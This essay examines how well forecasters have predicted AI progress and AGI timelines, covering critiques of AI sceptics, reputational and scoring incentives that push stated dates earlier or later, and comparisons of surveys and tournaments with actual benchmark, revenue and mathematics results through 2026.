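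Zitron also wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for Gemini was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. He thought the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a spreadsheet Zitron had used to question Anthropic's 2025 revenue counted 1–10 March twice, left out 1–10 February, and treated two autumn months as one.

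These errors are weak evidence about when AGI will come. A company can be overvalued while its technology improves, as many internet companies were in 1999. Zitron could still be right that AI investment is a bubble. Luu accepts that valuations may fall but argues that the models would still exist if OpenAI and Anthropic went bankrupt. A crash could delay AGI by reducing the money for new computing power, but it wouldn't show that the models had never been any good.

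Zitron's claims about what AI can do bear more directly on timelines. According to Luu, he argued in 2024 that models' tendency to make things up had improved as much as it ever would. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". He has also said that progress towards AGI will never happen. Luu notes that these statements imply almost no improvement between late 2023 and 2026, although Zitron conceded some limited improvement in mid-2026. These claims look like the worst part of his record, because models went from writing short pieces of code to carrying out whole projects in that period.

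Zitron's defenders often say that he is merely early. Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, complains that people who warn of a bubble are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". His complaint is reasonable for financial claims, since shares can be overpriced for years before they fall. But the defence doesn't apply to the claim that models failed to improve last year, because that claim is about the past.

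Some of Zitron's defenders reinterpret his claims about AI's capabilities as claims about its finances. The forum user simianwords listed his 2024 statement that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year" as a failed prediction. Another user replied that by "fixed" Zitron had meant a viable business. If so, better video would not refute him, but we also couldn't learn anything about AI's abilities from his statement.

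Heer reports that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. Zitron also wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dated predictions after that. He may have learned that nobody can time a crash, or found that vague predictions are safer, but in either case his later forecasts will be harder to score.

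The growth in his audience suggests that his readers didn't punish these errors much. But public interest in AI also grew enormously over the same period, and some readers may subscribe for his reporting on company accounts or for his style.

### The sceptics' defence

The simplest defence of the sceptics is that a person who wanted to get rich from AI would not criticise it. This is fairly convincing for Marcus. He had already founded and sold an AI company, and he says investors wanted to fund only language models, so he could probably have raised money much more easily by praising them. It is less convincing for Zitron, who kept his technology clients while criticising the industry.

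Sceptics also face accusations as crude as the ones they make. Luu notes that many sceptics dismiss anyone who thinks AI works as a self-interested liar. After publishing the review, Luu received messages from people who wrongly believed Luu worked at Nvidia. In both cases, people guessed at a motive instead of checking the claim.

Marcus also has a public-spirited reason to argue against early dates. He thinks that people who warned of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity, helped to make them rich, and convinced the US government that language models were vital to national survival. The hosts of the private talk in 2018 had a similar fear, so they kept their short timelines confidential. Marcus argues that the early dates are false as well as harmful, but anyone who believes they do this much damage has an incentive to find them wrong. Despite expecting AGI later, Marcus wants much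 more work on AI safety and says that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot".

Marcus's technical arguments also don't depend on his motives. In the 1998 experiment, he trained small neural networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could repeat some new even numbers, but they systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A person would immediately see that the rule was to copy the input. Anyone can check this result by repeating the experiment. People dispute whether it reveals the limits of vastly larger systems that can write and run their own programs.

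The same is true of criticism of a well-known graph by METR, which shows AI systems completing longer and longer tasks. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* describes a critique by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who argue that the graph is a poor basis for predicting what future AI will do. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, found so many problems with the method that he thinks no meaningful conclusions can be drawn from it. Luu, who has no career in scepticism to protect and thinks AI is improving rapidly, also considers METR's measure meaningless.

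## Do scoring and reputation reward late dates or early ones?

Zitron eventually decided that attaching dates to his predictions wasn't very useful. A distant date gives a forecaster some of the same protection from being proved wrong as no date. Someone who predicts AGI in 2027 can be publicly wrong on 1 January 2028, while someone who predicts it in 2060 can't miss that deadline until 2061, when most of today's forecasters will have retired. Forecasters who care about their reputation therefore seem to have a reason to prefer late dates.

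### How a late date can fail early

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a compromise of twenty years, which he thought was near enough to attract attention and far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine today. He added that twenty years may also be about as long as a typical forecaster has left to work, "bounding the reputational risk of a bold prediction" (quoted in Carrigan 2023, *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*).

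*How We're Predicting AI*, a study of past predictions, found that people tended to place AI 15 to 25 years ahead, but found no support for another popular idea, that they predict AI just before their own deaths. The cluster fits Bostrom's account, but honest forecasters with little idea when AI would arrive might also have said "twenty years". If forecasters chose dates just past their own retirement, older people would name nearer dates, and the study would probably have found a link with lifespan too.

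Announcing a very late date is also risky, because AGI could arrive before it. Suppose a forecaster privately has a median of 2036 and thinks the yearly chance of AGI is constant. If they announce that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, they have a 76% chance of being wrong by their own estimate (0.5^(4/10)). If they announce that it won't arrive until after 2060, that chance is 91% (1 − 0.5^(34/10)). So a distant date protects people who already think AGI is far off, and perhaps people who announce a date a few years later than they believe, but it does little to protect someone who expects AGI soon.

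If AGI arrives in 2036, a forecaster who said 2060 may face little criticism, because people may have more urgent things to discuss. But critics can sometimes find fault with a long forecast well before AGI arrives, as Alexander did in 2026 with Cotra's median of about 2050.

### Being wrong in company

A forecaster's reputation also depends on what other forecasters said. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information, even though this is bad for society.

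In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, but nobody knows which, including the managers. Smart managers get useful private information about the investment, while dumb ones get noise. Employers later judge the managers' ability from their decisions and how the investment turned out. If smart managers tend to see the same evidence, a disagreement suggests that at least one manager is dumb. The second manager can avoid that suspicion by copying the first, and if both turn out wrong, employers may blame evidence that would have misled anyone.

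In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding usually doesn't require smart managers to make similar errors, as Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. Suppose that most people give a 55% chance to AGI before 2040, and that each researcher's private evidence is right 60% of the time. Ana's evidence favours an early date, so she says "before 2040". Ben's evidence favours a late date, but it and Ana's cancel out, which leaves him at 55%. He will look able if he turns out to be right, so he says "before 2040" too, and nobody learns that his evidence contradicted Ana's. If the general view had been 45% and Ana had said "after 2040", Ben would have ignored evidence for an early date in the same way.

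Asking for probabilities would help here. Ben could say 55%, while someone whose evidence agreed with Ana's would say 73%, so listeners could tell them apart.

But reputation can distort more detailed forecasts too. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who start from a shared estimate, which I will call the consensus, and have private evidence.

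 An honest forecaster reports a weighted average of the two:

honest date = *w* × (date that the private evidence suggests) + (1 − *w*) × (consensus date)

The weight *w* is larger when the private evidence is more reliable. Once the outcome is known, the audience infers the private evidence from the forecast and judges the forecaster by how close that evidence was to the truth. The forecaster knows that the evidence is noisy and expects the truth to lie between it and the consensus. They therefore do best by pretending that their evidence pointed to the date they actually expect, which replaces *w* with *w*².

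Ottaviani and Sørensen also model a contest in which only the most accurate of many forecasters wins. A forecaster who stays near the consensus would have to share the prize with many others, so everyone puts more weight on their own evidence than an honest forecaster would. If private evidence and consensus are equally reliable, the weight on private evidence, *w*, is 0.5 for an honest forecaster, 0.25 for one trying to look well informed, and about 0.62 for one in the contest.

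| Forecaster's aim | Consensus 2045, own evidence 2030 | Consensus 2030, own evidence 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 2037.5 | 2037.5 |
| Look well informed | 2041.3 | 2033.8 |
| Win the contest | 2035.7 | 2039.3 |

Wanting to look well informed moves a forecaster's stated date nearly four years toward the consensus, whether that is later or earlier. Competing in a contest moves it almost two years away from the consensus.

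The four-year shift depends on an audience that takes forecasts at face value. If the audience expects forecasters to shade their estimates, it corrects for the shading, which then no longer helps the forecasters. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become vaguer instead of biased. In their simplest example, forecasters say only "high" or "low". An AI researcher who will say only that AGI is "not close" may be protecting their reputation in this way.

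Evidence from finance doesn't settle which motive is stronger. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which forecasters seemed to exaggerate their private information, as the contest model predicts. *On the relation between forecast precision and trading profitability of financial analysts* (2013) cites one study in which analysts with strong reputations made similar predictions, and others in which analysts departed from the consensus.

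Some of the disagreement may come from differences between forecasters. The shading model assumes that people don't know how able they are. Those who do know have a reason to exaggerate, because able forecasters have better evidence and so depart from the consensus more often. This could explain a finding that older economic forecasters stray further from the consensus than younger ones. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* also implies that people with strong reputations are less likely to herd, partly because their reputation protects them if they turn out to be wrong. Hinton and Bengio risked less by announcing early dates in 2023 than a new lecturer would have.

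Forecasters may also want to stay close to what they said before. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) describes an earlier model in which able experts follow new evidence that contradicts their first opinion, while less able ones sometimes stick to that opinion. If someone said 2060 in 2019 and the evidence since then favours an earlier date, wanting to seem consistent will make their current forecast too late. The same motive will make a forecast too early if the person first said 2027 and the evidence now favours a later date.

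### Rewards that arrive with the event

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, describe an incentive that favours early dates regardless of the consensus. It applies to events with no scheduled date, such as volcanic eruptions, wars and technological breakthroughs. If AGI arrives next year, forecasters who expected it can collect their reward immediately. Forecasters who doubt that AGI will come soon may have to wait decades for theirs. Most people prefer a reward now to the same reward later, so they care more about their score in the cases where AGI comes early.

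Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and a further 30% chance that it comes between 2030 and 2040, so their honest probability for 2040 is 50%. They receive their score in 2030 if AGI has arrived by then and in 2040 otherwise, and they care twice as much about a score they get in 2030. Under the squared-error rule, which normally rewards honesty, the forecaster who reports a probability *G* expects a penalty of

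0.2 × 2 × (1 − *G*)² + 0.3 × (1 − *G*)² + 0.5 × *G*²

This is lowest when *G* is 58%, so the forecaster does best by overstating the chance of AGI by eight percentage points.

Hoga and Lehmann's theorem extends this to forecasts that give a probability for every date. Let *T* be the number of years until the event, and let *F*(*t*) be the chance that the forecaster really gives to its happening within *t* years. If it hasn't happened by a final date τ, the forecaster receives their score then, and *T* counts as τ. The scoring rule adds up the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome at every moment, with the outcome counted as 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. This rule is proper for a patient forecaster. For one who discounts future rewards at a rate *r*, the best report is

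*G*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) × E[e^(−*rT*) | *T* ≤ *t*] / E[e^(−*rT*)]

Here e^(−*rT*) is the present value of one unit of reward received after *T* years, and E is an average over the forecaster's beliefs. The top of the fraction is the average present value if the event happens within *t* years, and the bottom is the average over all cases. Earlier rewards are worth more, so the fraction is always at least 1. The best report therefore gives the event at least as high a probability of happening by any given date as the forecaster believes it has.

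The formula becomes simpler if the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely at any time between now and τ:

*G*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*rt*)) / (1 − e^(−*r*τ))

If τ is 20 years, the honest median is 10 years away. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the best report has a median of about 7.6 years and puts the chance of AGI within five years at 35%, up from the honest 25%. Its median would be about 9 years at a discount rate of 2% and 5.7 years at 10%.

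The same reasoning can favour late dates if a reward loses value once AGI exists. A forecaster might expect AGI to make everyone rich or kill everyone, and in either case a good reputation would be worth less afterwards. If they care half as much about their score when AGI arrives as when it doesn't, and timing makes no difference to them, they do best by reporting 33% when they believe the probability is 50%. Hoga and Lehmann don't consider this case, but it follows from their general point that a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty whenever some outcomes matter more to the forecaster than others.

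### The test on Metaculus

To see whether people respond to the incentive, Hoga and Lehmann used data from Metaculus, a website where forecasters earn points and a reputation for accuracy. They compared 775 questions with fixed dates, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, with 798 questions about events that could be confirmed early but not ruled out early. They studied 202 forecasters who each answered at least 40 questions of both kinds.

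Events that forecasters gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time if their date was fixed, but only 17.1% of the time if they could happen early. Hoga and Lehmann then adjusted for differences in topic and compared each forecaster's answers across the two kinds of question. They estimated that an event with a true chance of 30% received an average forecast of 32.9% if its date was fixed and 36.4% if it could happen early. For events that could happen early and had a true chance of 70%, the average forecast was 79%.

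The gap hardly changed when the analysis included only each person's first or last forecast on a question, so repeated updates by the same people don't explain it. The gap is good evidence that Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of unscheduled events.

It is weaker evidence that impatience was the reason. Half of the forecasts covered less than 118 days, and ordinary impatience makes little difference over such a short time. If an event is equally likely on any day of a 118-day period, a discount rate of 5% a year would raise a forecast of 32.9% by about 0.2 percentage points, but the measured gap was 3.5 points. To produce the whole gap, forecasters would have to value a point a year from now at about 38% of a point today. Some forecasters may be that impatient for points on a website, but they may instead overestimate how quickly things happen.

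Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a cognitive bias could have the same effect, but think the data favour impatience. They looked at another 197 questions where an early answer could only be "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts on these questions tended to be too low, as their theory predicts, though the pattern was less clear. But someone who expects things to happen sooner than they do would also expect Germany to be knocked out too soon, so this check doesn't separate the two explanations very well.

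Only 2–3% of the forecasts were about AI. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow with the time horizon. They also suspect their study understates how much fully self-interested forecasters would distort their forecasts, because people like to be honest and may not understand the scoring. They warn against applying their estimate to other settings, so we can't use the 3.5 points to work out how many years early an AGI forecast is likely to be.

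### How Metaculus handles early answers

Metaculus has tried to remove some rewards for early dates. Its *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten five-year questions. Each has a 50% chance of resolving "yes" this week and otherwise resolves "no" after five years. An optimist who gives all ten a 99% chance looks very accurate after a week, when five have resolved "yes". The other five don't resolve "no" until the five years are up.

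Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 99% forecast scores −0.01 if it is right and −4.6 if it is wrong, while a 50% forecast scores −0.69 either way. The optimist, who forecasts 99%, averages −0.01 after a week but −2.3 after five years. An honest forecaster, who forecasts 50%, averages −0.69 at both points. To prevent the optimist from winning a medal after a week, Metaculus counts each question in its original medal period even if the question closes early.

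A related problem would arise if Metaculus averaged each forecaster's score only until a question resolved. On a ten-year question about whether AGI will arrive, the first year's forecast would determine the whole score if AGI came after one year, but only a tenth of it if AGI didn't come within the ten years. Forecasters could exploit this by starting close to 100% and lowering their estimates later. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site prevents this by giving everyone a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so the first year counts for a tenth in both cases.

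This removes the unfair weighting but not the effect of impatience, since forecasters still get their points soon after an event happens. The medal rule does more to reduce that effect, because everyone has to wait until the period ends. Hoga and Lehmann prefer a similar remedy, which is to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and withhold all rewards until then. For AGI, though, a reward in 2046 may be too distant to motivate anyone. An organiser could make later rewards larger, but at a discount rate of 5%, a reward in twenty years would have to be 2.7 times as large as one today. The organiser would also need to know how impatient each forecaster is.

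### Tournaments, reports and the media

Prizes can distort a tournament even when its scoring rule is proper. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that if only the top forecaster wins, predicting something surprising can improve the chance of winning, because everyone else will have predicted the likely outcome. The title of superforecaster has a similar effect, since it brings prestige and rewards reaching the top 2% rather than being as accurate as possible. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes a contestant who estimated the chance of each result, modelled what rivals would submit, and then chose a forecast to beat them. Adding more events doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues disproved the common belief that contestants become roughly truthful as the number of events grows, in *Hedging and Approximate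 Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*.

Metaculus divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total score, and considers this close to proper when there are many independent questions. Squaring rewards some risk. A guaranteed score of 10 earns 100 shares, while an even chance of 0 or 20 earns 200 on average. This matters little if luck evens out across many questions, but questions about AI often depend on the overall pace of progress, so someone who bets on unusually fast progress could win or lose on most of them at once. Metaculus reduces the weight of closely related questions for this reason.

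Prizes don't favour early dates as such, because a contestant could gamble on unusually slow progress as easily as on unusually fast progress. They do favour early dates if the tournament pays out as soon as AGI arrives, because only people who bet on an early date can collect quickly. Most of this advantage disappears when questions have fixed dates, such as a question about the best model's score on a given test at the end of the year.

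Published reports rarely receive a formal score. Colleagues and funders judge them within months, mostly by their reasoning and by how plausible the date seems, so the herding models fit this setting better than Hoga and Lehmann's theorem. The date in a report on AGI would then move toward the one its readers already expected. Forecasters can reduce this effect by showing how they reached their date, which gives readers something to judge besides how far it is from their own.

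In the media, correctly predicting an early date can improve a forecaster's reputation very quickly. Hoga and Lehmann give the example of a public intellectual who makes a prediction on social media and gains a reputation for insight as soon as it comes true. They also describe the "forecaster's dilemma", in which the public looks back at old forecasts mainly after an extreme event, such as the 2008 financial crisis. People who always predict disaster then look more skilful than careful forecasters. A commentator who has said "AGI by 2028" for years could become famous if it happens, and may lose little if it doesn't.

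However, commentators with long timelines can also earn quick rewards by predicting each January that AGI will not arrive that year. Marcus made such predictions for 2025 and 2026. These predictions usually come true even if AGI is fairly near, so a sceptic gets a small reward nearly every year, while someone who predicts AGI in 2028 waits for one large reward that may never come.

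## Which way have AI forecasts missed?

Forecasters' incentives show only which way they might lean, so we need to check their forecasts against what happened. Many forecasts about AI's test scores, costs and sales have come due since 2021. Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too cautious. The clearest misses in the other direction came from people who run AI companies.

### Steinhardt's contests

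In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind. The table compares their central forecasts for the first year with the results.

| Test | What it measures | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
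|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely. Only the results on the test with altered images, which measures robustness more than ability, were worse than they expected.

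The size of the MATH miss depended on timing. The best score was about 7% until the day the question closed, when a newly released result showed a system called Minerva reaching 50.3%. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic. But the jump surprised careful forecasters too. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate prediction for 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score that high by then.

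The MMLU miss did not depend on a single day. But Hypermind limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, so some may have looked more confident than they were.

Some forecasters had adjusted by the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's forecasts, published in July 2022, had been slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU, and the crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's median for MMLU, 72.5%, was again far too low. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had seen one large surprise and allowed for more, and nothing suggests that they had gained a new motive to predict fast progress.

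### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

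| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants in one online discussion cited other figures for the superforecasters' olympiad forecast, 1% and "at least 5%". The second was based on the full report, which gave 2025 as the superforecasters' 5th-percentile year. The organisers' own figure of 2.3% is the best one to use, but by any of these figures the superforecasters thought the result very unlikely.

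Christiano and Yudkowsky, both known for taking AI seriously, also thought olympiad gold by 2025 was unlikely. According to the same discussion, Christiano had given it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%.

The spending forecasts look even worse. One participant in the discussion recalled that the superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, an average growth rate of less than 9% a year. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) credits Kokotajlo with correctly predicting in 2021 that AI would earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs of more than $100 million. If so, companies reached the superforecasters' 2030 figure about seven years early.

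The same tournament participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

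Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Accuracy also barely correlated with participants' views on long-term risk, so we can't use the tournament to decide whose view of the more distant future to trust. A better test will come in 2030, when the tournament scores a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

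### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed had fairly short timelines, and they forecast the 2025 benchmark scores more accurately. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of open-ended machine learning research. They underestimated scores in cybersecurity (forecast 62%, result 82%) and computer use (forecast 60%, result 72.6%), but overestimated scores on a test of fixing real software faults (forecast 88%, result 80.9%).

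They were much further off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But even if they had started from the right figure, about $6.4 billion, and assumed it would triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

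Members of this group who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later. If short timelines made people exaggerate near-term progress, those with the shortest timelines should have done worst.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel underestimated progress in 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. On 20 April 2026, the length was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a more extreme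 case. Soon after that survey closed, AI reached 33% on a hard coding test, which was the panel's median forecast for the end of 2030.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which many readers had dismissed as hype, also underestimated progress.

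### Mathematics in 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI, Claude, had helped to find. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, only one of which had been solved in 25 years.

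About 14 months before the proof, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to do so. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the survey's median expert estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures.

These forecasts would have been higher if the question had asked only about finding a proof. For the question to resolve "yes", the Clay Institute has to accept the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to give only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030. The Clay Institute can't accept Alpöge's proof before late 2028, so Mayland's 2% will probably earn an excellent score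 even though AI did what the question was about during that period. The institute might not accept the proof by 2030 either, since seven years passed between the publication of the earlier solution and the award of its prize.

Forecasts on Metaculus raise the same difficulty. In June 2026, the median forecast of 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but that question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a journal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so the proof may not count. A broader question, listed beside isinlor's *Next millenium prize problem solved by AI* (2020), asked when anyone would solve the next problem, by any method, and its median in November 2025 was September 2031.

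Panellists who gave low forecasts often argued that current AI could apply known techniques but could not produce the deep new ideas that such problems need. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Panellists who gave high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland said that his forecast depended most on whether to take Hassabis seriously. AI had helped to prove at least one of the problems 22 months after Hassabis spoke, so on this occasion he was a better guide than the Clay Institute's president, despite his commercial interest in AI.

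*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four. The proof alone could have been luck, but this many resolved problems means that the low forecasters had misjudged what the technology could do.

### How far the surveys moved

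The median date that AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The survey that Yudkowsky cited in 2017 also implied a date of about 2060 for machines that could do every task, so the typical forecast hardly changed for years and then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

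A forecaster who sees no news should move their median a little later each year. If they think the yearly chance of AGI is constant and their median is 38 years away, it will still be 38 years away after a year without AGI, so it moves from 2060 to 2061. The 2047 median is therefore about 14 years earlier than it would have been without news. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both came out between the two surveys, are the obvious cause of the shift. However, the surveys didn't reach exactly the same people, and Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

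The Forecasting Research Institute's panel twice rated how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale of 1 to 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that over nine months the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The panel's 2026 median of 2050 is harder to compare with earlier forecasts, and doesn't mean that experts have become more cautious since 2023, because the panel used a different definition and recruited different people.

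These shifts show that researchers came to think their earlier dates were too late. The new dates may still be wrong, since researchers can overreact to an exciting year.

### Dates that came too early

People who predict that AI will do something very soon have also been wrong, sometimes badly. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) listed five prominent predictions as settled by September 2026. Only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 (Hinton), that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Amodei), that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Altman) and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk).

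Five predictions is a small sample, and the website deliberately picks the loudest ones, which are likely to be extreme. The misses also differ in size. Musk's was enormous, but whether agents joined the workforce in 2025 depends on what counts as joining it. By then, agents could fix many software faults but could not do most people's jobs.

Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts by expecting whatever they predict within six months to take between six and 18. If he is right, their dates are biased but still informative. The correction wouldn't fix the prediction about radiologists, which was for five years ahead and was still wrong years after its deadline.

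A few predicted dates for AGI have also passed. Ord reported eight people's median forecasts from 2017, and one of them was 2024. That isn't a serious error, because a median leaves a 50% chance that AGI comes later. Musk's prediction left much less room for a later date.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. At that rate, changes that the scenario fitted into 12 months would take about 18. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. Their scenario was too fast, although most forecasters had erred by more in the other direction.

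Nobody can yet judge the scenario's most important claim, that AI would automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts back toward it, after METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. They calculated from this estimate that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

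Researchers outside this group also thought 2027 was possible. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that those surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by then. If it doesn't arrive, Lifland and colleagues will have a lot to explain, unlike people who gave it a 10% chance.

### Why an early benchmark doesn't settle the date of AGI

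AGI needs many abilities, so it can't arrive before the last of them. Suppose it needs mathematical skill, which a forecaster expects in 2035, and the ability to learn a job over several months, which they expect in 2040. If AI masters mathematics in 2026, the forecaster predicted mathematical skill nine years too late but may still reasonably expect AGI in 2040. They should move the AGI date earlier only if the surprise suggests that the other ability will come sooner too, for example because AI that is good at mathematics speeds up AI research.

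Much of the disagreement between Erdil and Lifland is like this. Epoch AI points out that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because they think the benchmarks measure little of what matters. Even the test of machine learning research consists mostly of tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. Mathematics is even tidier, because a computer can check a proof.

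Using AI in the physical world adds another delay. Mayland expected driverless cars to provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to build vehicles and satisfy regulators city by city. That forecast isn't due yet, but a cautious superforecaster could easily beat the experts on it.

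The revenue figures are evidence against the view that AI is impressive but not very useful. Customers paid the three companies almost five times as much at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. Even a group with short timelines had expected slower growth.

### Were incentives to blame?

In the tournament, superforecasters, who have no AI careers to protect, gave the AI results a lower probability than the experts, whose figure was about two and a half times as high. In Todd's comparison, the public was also among the furthest behind, and most people have no professional reason to give any date. If fear of looking alarmist had caused the late forecasts, people with a reputation to protect within AI should have been the latest.

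The ranking fits how much each group knows about AI better than it fits their incentives. Company leaders, who see models before anyone else, expected the fastest progress, followed by researchers and then generalists. The leaders slightly overestimated progress, which could be due to their need for funding or to enthusiasm for their own work.

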